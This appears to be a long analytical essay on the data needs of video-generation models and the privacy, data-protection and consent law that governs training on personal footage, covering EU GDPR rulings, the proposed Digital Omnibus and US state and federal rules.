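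Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all earlier models, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource.

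Progress has not shown the slowdown one might expect if developers were running out of useful text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined loss figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, tested on code from its own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A loss curve can't show whether better methods, larger models or new data caused the change.

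"Algorithmic progress" in such estimates often includes better data. Ho and colleagues count a model's data as part of its recipe, so cleaner text raises b just as a better network does. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and models. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Over that period, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold.

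This result supports the view that data matters, but it does not show that developers need private data. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended. The 2025 collection came from much broader scrapes of the public web, from which a program selected the pages most likely to improve a model. Text developers got these gains by collecting and sorting pages that anyone could read. To do the same, a video developer would need to download from YouTube in bulk, which is what the current lawsuits are about.

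Patel and Han warn that careful sorting may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think better network designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment with small models can't measure.

None of these yearly rates applies directly to video. Ho and colleagues' tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and language models have recently gained a lot from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Few such problems exist for training video generators. The smaller experiments with video and robots are a safer guide. In one of them, varying the colours of a robot's training pictures seemed to help more than increasing the footage 50-fold. Better methods can clearly replace a lot of footage in particular cases, but a sixfold gain every year is not a reasonable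 assumption.

### Can better methods overcome a shortage of data?

In an essay, the research organisation Forethought examines whether a lack of data could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve faster and faster. It concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

The essay describes three kinds of data shortage. A developer short of quantity needs more of what it has, one short of quality needs better examples of the same skills, and one short of coverage has no examples of a skill at all. Most private footage worth paying for would fill gaps in coverage, since it shows things that public video doesn't.

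Forethought accepts that with today's methods, AI would need millions of examples of every job, and that collecting them could take decades. But it argues that AI researchers working inside a data centre could first invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly, so a method developed on digital tasks should also work on physical ones. With such a method, a few months of recording would provide enough examples.

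Forethought expects two things to slow this down. Once AI systems are better than human experts, they will have no experts left to learn from, and there will be no textbooks on the techniques they invent. However, each of these makes every step harder by about the same proportion, so progress would still speed up. For example, two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month might instead take six months and six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if such effects more than doubled the total time.

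In the recording stage of Forethought's scenario, 1,000 people in each job wear head cameras for four months, which would give an AI system 300 years of experience. That is 600,000 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year. Micro1's contractors already record that much in about four months, so the pace is realistic for one job, but the scenario requires it for thousands of jobs.

The weakest part of the argument is the efficient learning method, which doesn't exist yet. Forethought estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes, and it concedes that nobody knows how much this has improved. The sixfold yearly gain doesn't show how much, because a model can need less computation without needing less data. One reader of Forethought's newsletter adds that an intelligence explosion may be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently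 as people do, since good judgement about new research has to come from few examples. If so, the efficient method would arrive too late to prevent the damage from the data shortage.

Forethought also admits that much of the measured progress in algorithms may be progress in data, as Patel and Han found. If those gains came from sorting a fixed stock of human writing, they may be hard to repeat once the sorting is done. Another objection is that some methods help only in very large training runs, so they can't replace growth in computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

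Owners might also refuse to share their data. Forethought illustrates this with three firms that make bread, butter and cheese, each earning $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would earn $9, or $3 each. But if only two sold, the industry would earn $5, and the third firm could demand $4 of that because the other two would depend on it. Each firm would prefer to be the one that holds out, so the deal may never happen. This is a danger with hospital records or factory processes, which few organisations hold, but less so with video of kitchens, because a developer can film other kitchens.

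### Access or algorithms?

Trask and Strahm's claim that access to data is the main obstacle looks weak when a developer only wants more of the same footage. The developer can train on its existing clips many times with little loss of quality, and better labels or training methods often help more than additional hours of footage. But repetition can't supply what the footage lacks, and a generator can't be relied on to produce it correctly. If no simulator covers the missing scenes either, someone has to film them or share existing recordings.

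Better methods can also make access more valuable. When a method saves computation, a developer can train a larger model with the same computation, and a shortage of unique data seems to hurt larger models more. Other methods let a developer use footage it would once have thrown away. Latent actions, for example, make it possible to use clips in which software can't track the hands. As a company improves its methods over a few years, getting footage may therefore become its main problem.

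A developer can find out which problem it has by testing its model separately on scenes its training footage covers and scenes the footage doesn't cover. If the model fails on both, longer training or a better method is probably the cheaper remedy. If it fails only on the unfamiliar scenes, the developer has a good reason to pay for new footage and can tell the seller what it should show.

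## Data-protection and privacy law

Training a model on useful footage may still be unlawful, because the people filmed have rights that the owner of the file can't sign away. European law protects almost everyone recognisable in a video, public or private. American law protects fewer people, and their protection depends on the state, the software a developer uses and sometimes what a company promised its customers.

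### When a video is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A video can meet this definition without mentioning a name if the developer or someone else could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, such as a face search, the uploader's account or a house number in the background. A clip of waves on an empty beach is not personal data, though the account name and location attached to it may be.

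A family that films a birthday party for itself doesn't have to comply with the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption doesn't cover a company that later obtains the file. Storing, cutting, captioning and training on the clip all count as processing personal data, so the company needs a legal ground. The GDPR lists six, but only consent and legitimate interests are realistic for commercial training. Developers usually rely on legitimate interests, since they could hardly ask everyone who appears in millions of clips for consent. In *Large language models and data protection* (2024), Privacy International calls legitimate interests the only ground that could apply to training language models, and doubts that indiscriminate scraping meets its conditions.

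### Faces, voices and sensitive information

The GDPR gives extra protection to some kinds of information, including information about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may not process this information unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Biometric data gets the same protection only when a company processes it to identify a particular person.

An ordinary recording of a face or voice becomes specially protected biometric data only when software measures the face or voice to recognise whose it is. A developer that runs face recognition over its clips to collect every appearance of one person therefore creates such data. Training a generator to draw faces in general probably doesn't, because it doesn't require identifying anyone.

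Videos can also reveal sensitive information. Footage of a christening reveals a family's religion, and footage of a hospital visit reveals something about the patient's health. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in one batch without being able to sort it first, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole batch when even one item is sensitive and no exception applies. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) repeats this ruling as a warning to AI developers but does not otherwise address sensitive data.

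Taken literally, the ruling means that a single video of a christening could make a collection of a million clips unlawful. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says that such a strict reading would permanently rule out large-scale AI training. Older EDPB guidelines on video cameras are less strict and do not treat footage of someone in a wheelchair as sensitive in itself. There is also an exception for information that people have clearly chosen to make public about themselves. It helps with parents who post a christening video, but doesn't extend to a cousin who appears in the background.

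### The legitimate-interests test on a family video

Suppose a woman posts a video of her son's sixth birthday on a public page. The boy's grandmother, two of his friends and a neighbour talking over the fence also appear in it. The platform and a rival that has scraped the page both want to train video generators on the clip, and neither has asked anyone for consent.

The EDPB wrote its opinion at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises many large American technology companies in Europe. It expects national regulators to take the opinion into account but leaves them to decide each case. A company that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-step test, and failing any step makes the training unlawful.

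The company must first name an interest that is lawful, precise and real. The EDPB accepts, for example, developing a chatbot to assist users. Developing a generator that makes short videos for paying customers would probably qualify too, but "future AI products" is too vague. The rival has an extra difficulty because an interest that is contrary to law can't be legitimate, and the EDPB mentions breaches of intellectual property rules when discussing this requirement. A dispute over how a company copied a video can therefore also weaken its position under privacy law.

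The company must then show that it needs the personal data. The processing isn't necessary if a model that involves no personal data could achieve the same purpose just as effectively. The amount of data must also be proportionate, and experiments on extra footage can be evidence of whether it is. A developer whose own tests show, as the driving study did, that a hundredth of the footage works almost as well would struggle to justify collecting the rest if it showed identifiable people. The developer would have a much stronger case if its model failed on children's parties because the training data included none, but a regulator could still ask why it didn't pay consenting families to film some, as companies already pay people to film household chores.

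The last step is to weigh the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people in the video. Regulators consider how private the information is, how many people the training affects, whether they include children, and what harm could follow. They also consider whether those people could reasonably expect this use. According to the EDPB, that can depend on factors such as whether the video was public, the person's relationship with the company, and whether the person knows the video is online. A notice in a privacy policy doesn't by itself show that people could expect the use.

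The answer can differ for each person in the same clip. The mother has an account, chose to make the video public and may have received a notice about training. The neighbour may not know that the video exists. The boy can't be said to have chosen anything. None of them has any relationship with the rival, which probably can't contact them. The video's age matters too, because few people who posted a video before 2022 could have expected anyone to train a generator on it. Privacy International makes the same point about text.

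A company that would otherwise fail this step can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can react, and letting them opt out without giving a reason. It also suggests excluding websites that object to scraping or deal with particularly sensitive subjects.

On these facts, I think the platform has a reasonable case regarding the mother, provided she could opt out before training began. Its case is weaker for the neighbour and weakest for the children. The rival has a weaker case than the platform for all of them. If the mother had shared the clip only with relatives, both companies would probably lose, because hardly anyone expects a private family video to be used for training.

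### Meta and the Cologne court

A German court applied the same test to real posts in May 2025. Meta had announced a year earlier that it would train AI models on what Europeans post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta postponed the plan at the Irish regulator's request. After the EDPB published its opinion, Meta returned with a revised plan that covered adults' public posts, including photos and videos, and their conversations with its AI. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction against the use of the posts.

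The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May to block the training, four days before it was due to begin. The court accepted Meta's argument that no equally suitable but less intrusive method was available. Meta had said it needed European posts so that its models would reflect regional customs. In weighing Meta's interests against those of users, the court relied on Meta's safeguards, especially the right to object and the removal of some identifying details. It thought users could expect their posts to be used for training once Meta had announced this in 2024. It accepted that they could not have expected this for older posts, but found that the safeguards outweighed that concern.

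The judges also narrowed the ban on processing sensitive data. They held that when a post contains sensitive information about someone other than the poster, the ban takes effect only once that person asks Meta to remove it. This makes large-scale training possible, but puts the burden of asking on people who may never learn that they are in the data.

The association had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that stops the largest platforms from combining a user's data across services without consent. The court held that Meta doesn't combine data in this sense when it puts Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set, because it doesn't link posts by the same person.

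Lawyers disagree about the decision. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the dismissal convincing, while the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch (2025) considers the reasoning fundamentally flawed. Her *AI hot mess* draws on the accounts of two people who attended the hearing. They say the court relied on statements by a Meta manager that didn't meet the formal requirements for sworn evidence. It also gave great weight to a one-page press release that the Irish regulator had published the night before, which discussed no provision of the GDPR. The Hamburg regulator told the court that he had serious concerns and would try to stop the training in Germany. He dropped the plan after the ruling, for the sake of a consistent European position.

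Even Pesch concedes that Meta's announcement and opt-out gave users more say than its competitors gave theirs. X users mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training its Grok models on their posts by default.

The decision can't be appealed, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) points out, but it followed only a quick review and doesn't bind courts elsewhere. A second German court rejected a similar application in August 2025 because it saw no urgency, so it didn't decide whether the training was lawful. The Irish regulator chose not to prohibit the training but didn't formally approve it, and told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the safeguards worked.

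The ruling also helps video developers less than chatbot developers. The court found the balance acceptable partly because identifying details were removed. A model can still learn how Germans write from text without names and telephone numbers, but it can't learn how children's expressions change from birthday videos without faces. Training a video generator on recognisable people would therefore be harder to defend.

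### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission wants to reduce this uncertainty by writing AI training into the GDPR. Its proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that amends several digital laws to cut companies' costs, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI.

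The member states first resisted. In April 2026 Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, and a compromise text of 21 May left the article out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Their position went further than the privacy regulators wanted. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, had supported the idea if the law included safeguards, as Agence Europe also reported.

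On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, agreed a position that restores the clause as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that the article would expressly allow companies to use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests. People would have the right to object whichever legal ground a company uses. Sensitive data could be present only as a residue that the company did not set out to collect. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

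That exception would suit video developers well, since a christening among a million clips is the kind of residual data it describes. It would not cover hospital videos bought to teach a model about nursing, because the buyer intends to process health data.

noyb's *AI*, a statement from 23 October 2026, describes the clause as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that companies could use almost any personal data for AI, including decades-old posts and information about people who were never their customers. It dismisses the safeguards as duties that already exist. Most European companies have neither the data nor the money to compete, it adds, so the main beneficiaries would be large American ones.

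noyb goes too far in saying that such processing would become lawful automatically. Cornelißen notes that the balancing of interests remains, because it is part of the legal ground to which the new article refers. A milder objection is more persuasive. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, by a network of digital-rights groups, warns that a special rule for AI could create a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. A court that was already inclined to accept Meta's arguments would have another reason to do so.

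The Council also wants a new rule on pseudonymised data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. Such data would not count as personal for a buyer who can't identify the people behind it. This exemption should rarely apply to video of recognisable people. Even if a broker deleted the account names from home videos before selling them, an AI company with a face-search tool could often identify the people by their faces.

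None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb names Germany among the clause's supporters. Both accounts may be right, since Germany reportedly objected to trade secret and cookie rules rather than AI training. According to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October. Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating only after Parliament settles its position, so the existing test still applies to developers for now.

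### Objecting after a model exists

A person who objects before training can keep a clip out of the model. Under the GDPR, the person must explain their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. With an unconditional opt-out like the one the European Data Protection Board recommends, the person doesn't have to explain and the company can't refuse.

An objection made after training achieves less. The company may have to delete its copy of the clip and leave it out of future training, but the existing model stays as it is. Pesch notes that Meta's objection form applies only to future use.

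Data-protection law applies to a finished model if personal data remains in it. The EDPB holds that a trained model can contain personal data, and considers a model anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A model tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice can never meet that standard. If a model isn't anonymous, the right to erasure may apply to it as well as to the dataset.

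Regulators can also act without a request. They may fine the developer, or order it to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model, so long as the order is proportionate. They can consider the harm to the people concerned, the amount of data and the cost of compliance. Retraining a model like *Summer-22B* would cost roughly $150,000 in computation, based on the project's budget. A regulator is unlikely to require retraining over one birthday video, but might if a developer had knowingly trained on a million private videos.

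According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), if a company trains a model unlawfully but can prove that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Regulators can still punish the training itself, so a developer might pay a fine and keep using the model.

A bystander, such as the grandmother in the birthday video, has no account whose posts she could exclude, and she may not know which clips show her. To find them all, the developer would have to search its collection for her face, which would create the specially protected biometric data it had so far avoided. She has a right to object, but in practice she needs someone to tell her where the video is before she can use it.

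### Illinois and the Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states give their residents some rights over their personal data, such as the right to have it deleted, but these laws usually exclude information that people have made public themselves. A public birthday video could therefore fall outside these laws but still be fully protected in Europe.

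Illinois has the strictest rule on faces and voices. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to inform people in writing and get a written release before collecting their voiceprints or scans of their face geometry. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A developer that scanned a million Illinois residents without a release could in theory owe $1 billion at the lower rate. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the act about software that suggested names for faces in users' photos.

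The Illinois law doesn't treat a photograph as biometric data, but courts have let people sue over face scans that companies made from photographs. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a man who had never used Facebook but appeared in his friends' pictures. Facebook's software had turned his face into a string of numbers to check whether it matched a user, but the court found that those numbers couldn't identify him. The result is close to the European rule. The Illinois law probably covers recognising people in a video, but not merely training a model on video of their faces.

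The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act nationwide against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has twice ordered companies to delete models and algorithms built from customers' pictures. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required it to delete those files and the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2023 Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and delete any models and algorithms derived from customer videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

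These orders are harsher than an opt-out because the company loses the product as well as the data. But they followed broken promises and careless access to private recordings. A company that openly says it will train on public posts gives the FTC much less to object to. Changing the terms later is riskier, and in 2024 the agency's staff warned AI companies that doing so quietly could be deceptive.

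The FTC has since become more reluctant to restrict AI. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order unduly burdened innovation. The decision makes a deletion order less likely where a company's only fault is an unclear notice. But the case concerned fake reviews rather than personal data, so it doesn't show that the agency has given up on deletion orders.

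### California's training-data summaries

People can't exercise their data rights against a company if they don't know what data it trained on. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, partly addresses this by requiring developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each generative system they offer to Californians. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free ones.

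*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics a summary must cover. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kinds of data points, the dates of collection, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The summary must also state whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted material.

A family could learn from this that a generator had trained on personal information from the public internet, but not whether its own birthday video was included. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. The law doesn't require a searchable list of individual works. It also sets no penalties, so California would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

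xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has nonetheless challenged the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that the requirements are too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. Even a partial list of sources, it says, could tell competitors what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product and that xAI hasn't named a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state also told the appeals court that informing the public is "an important governmental interest", according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

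A district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law for xAI on 4 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, so xAI still has to comply. One of the appeals judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The summaries published so far are so general that it is hard to see which secrets they reveal, though the question would be fair if the law required more detail. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so the constitutional question will remain open whoever wins.

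### Children

Under the GDPR, companies must take particular care in the balancing test when the person is a child. The Court of Justice drew on this rule in the 2023 Meta case, when it doubted that improving a product could justify processing users' data on such a scale, "particularly in the case where that user is a child". An AI developer could argue that training a new model is more than improving a product, but the court's doubt would still count against the developer.

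Meta leaves posts by users under 18 out of its training data. This protects teenagers who have accounts, but not a six-year-old in a birthday video posted by his mother, because she is an adult. Excluding children by their appearance would require software to estimate the age of everyone in every clip. This is possible, but the software would make mistakes, and a generator trained on the remaining clips would be worse at showing families.

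American law has the same gap, because the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers personal information that an online service collects from a child under 13, but not what a parent uploads about one. Services must get a parent's consent before collecting this information, which includes photos, videos and voice recordings. Under rules that companies had to follow by April 2026, a service also needs separate consent to pass a child's data to another company for AI training. In 2022 the FTC made the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, delete algorithms built on data it had collected without parental consent.

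Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that a proposed class action in California accuses xAI of letting Grok generate sexual images of real people, including children, and of training the model on the results. No court has ruled on the claim, which concerns crime as well as privacy. If it is true, an opt-out for uploaded photos would not help the victims, because xAI would have trained on images that Grok generated, not on uploaded photos.

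### Private footage and public posts

The main rules differ in how much they depend on whether a video is public.

| Rule | Private footage | Public posts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR at present | Legitimate interests very hard to establish; consent is the safer ground | Legitimate interests possible, with safeguards and a right to object |
| Council's proposed Article 88bis | Could also cover private footage, after balancing | Would expressly support reliance on legitimate interests |
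| Illinois biometric law | Written release needed for identifying face scans and voiceprints | The same |
| FTC | Can act if a company breaks its promises or misuses recordings | Little to enforce if the company is open about training |
| California's AB 2013 | Summary must disclose personal information in general terms | The same |
| US children's privacy law | Covers what a service collects from a child under 13 | The same |

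The EU's ePrivacy Directive also protects videos that have never left a phone, because a company generally needs consent to read information stored on someone's device. The Council would add exceptions for purposes such as security and measuring a website's audience, but the exceptions Cornelißen lists don't include AI training. Even if Article 88bis becomes law, an app would still need permission to search a European's camera roll for training material.

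The directive protects a video less once its owner has backed it up online, because the company can then work from the copy on its own servers. Other people can also hand over someone's private material. According to a notice that Pesch reproduces, Meta doesn't train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. A mother who sends the birthday video only to her family therefore depends on every relative in the group not to share it with Meta's AI.

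## Consent of uploaders and of the people they film

A company can legally train a model on a video even if the people in it never agreed to that use. Platforms cite uploaders' acceptance of their terms, but this is a weak form of agreement and doesn't cover the other people involved.

In a hypothetical case, a father uses his phone to film a three-minute clip of his daughter's seventh birthday party. It shows the girl, three friends from school, her mother, her grandfather and the mother of one of the friends. A week later he posts it publicly on a video platform so that relatives abroad can watch it. Some years later, the platform's owner trains a video generator on it.

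| | Kept on the phone | Posted for friends and relatives | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The father | Chose to film | Chose to post, and accepted the platform's terms | Agreed only through those terms |
| The three other adults | Saw the phone and didn't object | The girl's mother agreed; nobody asked the other two | Nobody asked them |
| The girl | Her parents decided | Her parents decided | Nobody asked, beyond her father's acceptance of the terms |
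| Her three friends | One mother was there; the other parents probably expected some filming | Nobody asked their parents | Nobody asked their parents |

### The conditions of valid consent

European law defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of a person's wishes, and people must be able to withdraw it. The EDPB explains these conditions in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). A company that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent doesn't have to meet these conditions, but they are a good test of whether the father really agreed to the training.

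Someone who posted a clip in 2015 could not have given informed consent to its use in training today's video generators, because nobody could have told them about those generators then. Helen Nissenbaum, who studies privacy at Cornell Tech, argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011) that asking people to agree to a notice has a basic flaw, because it assumes they can understand every relevant fact at the moment they agree. Most people don't read the notice. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove cites a study in which only one or two of every thousand software shoppers opened the licence agreement. In another study, asking people to click "I agree" next to the terms raised readership by just 1 per cent.

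Solove adds that even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data. But if consent required full understanding, hardly anyone could consent to surgery. A short notice could tell the father that the company wants to train a video generator on the clip, that customers will pay to make videos with the generator, and that the company can't easily undo the training. Most people could make a sensible decision with that information.

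The uploader's consent wasn't specific either, because he accepted a licence that covers the company's business in general, including whatever that business later becomes. Solove compares such terms to a blank cheque, and cites a review of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms without the user's agreement.

Consent is voluntary only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that won't work unless its users agree to location tracking for advertising. Their consent is invalid because the app doesn't need the tracking to edit photos. By the same reasoning, consent to training isn't voluntary if people must give it in order to upload, since a site can host videos without training on them. People who earn a living from a channel are under more pressure to agree, because they can't leave the platform as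 easily as the father, who could have sent the clip to his relatives in a message.

The last condition, that people can change their minds, is the hardest for a developer to meet. According to JD Supra's summary, the EDPB holds that withdrawing consent should be as easy as giving it. A developer can make withdrawal easy, but it leaves existing models unchanged. Valid consent is still possible. The EDPB accepts that students can consent to having their photographs in a printed school magazine, even though nobody can recall the copies from readers. However, the school can tell students what the magazine will contain and roughly who will read it. A developer seeking consent to an equally permanent use can say much less about where the results will end up.

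The decision still affects the girl after her parents' authority over it ends. She turns 18 eleven years after the party, and by then the company may have trained many models on the clip.

### Public videos for a few people

The father's clip is a common kind of upload. *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* (Zuckerman and McGrady, 2026) reports that the median YouTube video has 41 views and that 4 per cent of videos have none. In the platform-wide statistics that Zheng and colleagues publish from random samples, about 68 per cent of videos have no more than 150 views. If that still holds for the 29 billion videos that Omdia counted, nearly 20 billion have no more than about 150 views.

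A video's content is better evidence than a low view count that the uploader wanted a small audience, because many people hope for a large one and don't get it. Zuckerman and McGrady's random samples included family birthdays, homework assignments, condominium board meetings and messages to friends. Many Hindi videos had comments containing terms of endearment, which suggests that spouses or relatives wrote them. The researchers point out that a recorded meeting with ten views has succeeded if those ten people missed the meeting, and that something has probably gone wrong if it goes viral. Some uploaders may not realise that their videos are public by default, or may assume that nobody will find them.

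These videos matter less to a developer than their number suggests, since a minority of long recordings make up most of YouTube's running time. They matter more for consent, because a company can reasonably assume that a professional creator wants strangers to watch but can't assume this about the father, even though both made their videos public.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the difference matters. She developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) because older theories barely covered surveillance in public places. On this theory, personal information can be shared and still be private, because each social setting has norms about where the information may go next. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to consult a specialist but not to tell the patient's employer. Passing information on violates privacy only if it breaks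 the norms of the setting where the information was shared.

A later version, in Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), describes any movement of information by five features. They are easiest to see if we compare what the father did with what a developer would do by buying the clip from the platform.

| Feature | The father shares the clip | A developer buys it for training |
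|---|---|---|
| Subject (whom it is about) | The people at the party | The same people |
| Sender | The father | The platform |
| Recipient | Friends and relatives | The developer and its staff |
| Type of information | Children's faces and voices, the inside of a home | The same, cut up and captioned |
| Transmission principle (the condition for passing it on) | Shared with people he trusts | Sold under a licence |

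Consent is only one possible transmission principle in the theory of contextual integrity. Others include confidentiality, a legal duty and a sale. Sharing information can therefore be a violation under the theory even if someone ticked a consent box, and acceptable without anyone's consent.

The theory also gives grounds to reject the argument that a public video is open to any use. Nissenbaum discusses a similar defence of street cameras, that anyone passing by could see the same people. But people can see a passer-by who is watching them and can't see who is watching through a camera, so the conditions have changed even though the street is just as public. Similarly, a stranger who comes across the birthday clip watches it once, while a developer copies it and trains on it repeatedly.

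The five features work less well when a platform trains its own model. The father gave the file to the company himself, so the use changes but the recipient barely does. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory may need use as a sixth feature, partly because a company that buys another can obtain data it could not otherwise have received. Google's training on YouTube videos is an even clearer reason to add it.

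A use of information that breaks an established norm can still be justified, because new uses can be better than old ones. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of the established norm, then considers who gains and loses, how broader values such as freedom and fairness are affected, and whether the new use serves the purposes of the setting. Health officials may sometimes use patients' information against their wishes to stop an infection spreading, because preventing disease is one of the purposes of medicine. Families share birthday videos to stay close. Training a generator on those videos doesn't serve that purpose, and could harm it if parents stopped posting.

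Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, warns that this method would work very badly in court. When a technology is new, a judge first has to find an older setting that resembles it, and each side will propose a different one. The father's lawyer might compare the platform to a family album, and the company's lawyer to a public noticeboard. The second stage is just as open to argument. Diamantis expects companies to win most of these disputes because they have more money and appear in court repeatedly. This is a good reason not to make contextual integrity the sole legal test, but it is a much weaker objection to using the theory to notice what has changed. The noticeboard comparison also doesn't seem very convincing for a clip with 41 views.

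### Bystanders

The grandfather and the children's friends never accepted any terms. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking individuals can't solve this problem. Platforms often don't know who appears in a picture because nobody has tagged them, and some uploaders have since deleted their accounts. A face search could find some of these people, but few would welcome it. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 77 per cent of 1,082 American adults opposed AI that identifies private individuals in images without their consent, and 7 per cent supported it.

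Consent should be easier to get for paid recording, since the company knows in advance who will wear the camera and where. But a first-person camera films whoever the wearer looks at, so someone paid by the hour to film chores at home will also record a partner, children and visitors. These people can object, but if the household needs the money, they too have something to lose by refusing.

Members of a household may still be able to settle the matter among themselves. In a study of shared smart devices that Kyi and colleagues cite, participants agreed on privacy preferences in 97.5 per cent of the scenarios, in just over three minutes. Agreement might be harder in a family where one person's wage depends on the decision.

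Co-workers are in a weaker position. The EDPB considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer, so it accepts their consent only in exceptional cases where refusing has no bad consequences. In its example, a film crew will be working in part of an office. The employer asks everyone who sits there for consent, and gives those who don't want to appear an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. Similarly, an employer in a factory where some workers wear head cameras could keep one production line free of cameras. The treatment of the textile worker who told NPR that nobody had explained her camera to her fell far short of this standard, and the people at the next table had presumably been told no more than she had.

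A market vendor who films at work cannot ask every passing customer for consent. The most practical way to protect those customers is to blur their faces before anyone trains on the footage. Zuckerman and McGrady explain that curators in Budapest blurred faces in discarded amateur photographs from the 1980s because the people in them had never agreed to be in an archive. Blurring should matter little to a robot developer, since the robot has to learn what hands do, but it would matter much more to the developer of a video generator. Blurring faces still leaves voices, homes and distinctive clothes in the recording.

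### What people say they accept

Support for training without consent is low in surveys, though the figures depend heavily on who asks and how. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI, mostly in Europe, whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90 per cent said no and 4 per cent said yes, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent of the practitioners.

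The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a site where users fill in each other's surveys, so the percentages may not hold for the general population. The gap between the two groups is more informative, because both answered the same question. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners know how slow and expensive it is to get permission and that their careers benefit from easy access to data, but most practitioners still opposed using data without permission.

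noyb, the group that filed complaints against Meta, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Europe. According to Decision Marketing's *Only 7% of Meta users agree with AI data grab policy*, 7 per cent said they didn't mind Meta using their personal data to train AI. More than a quarter had not heard of the plan.

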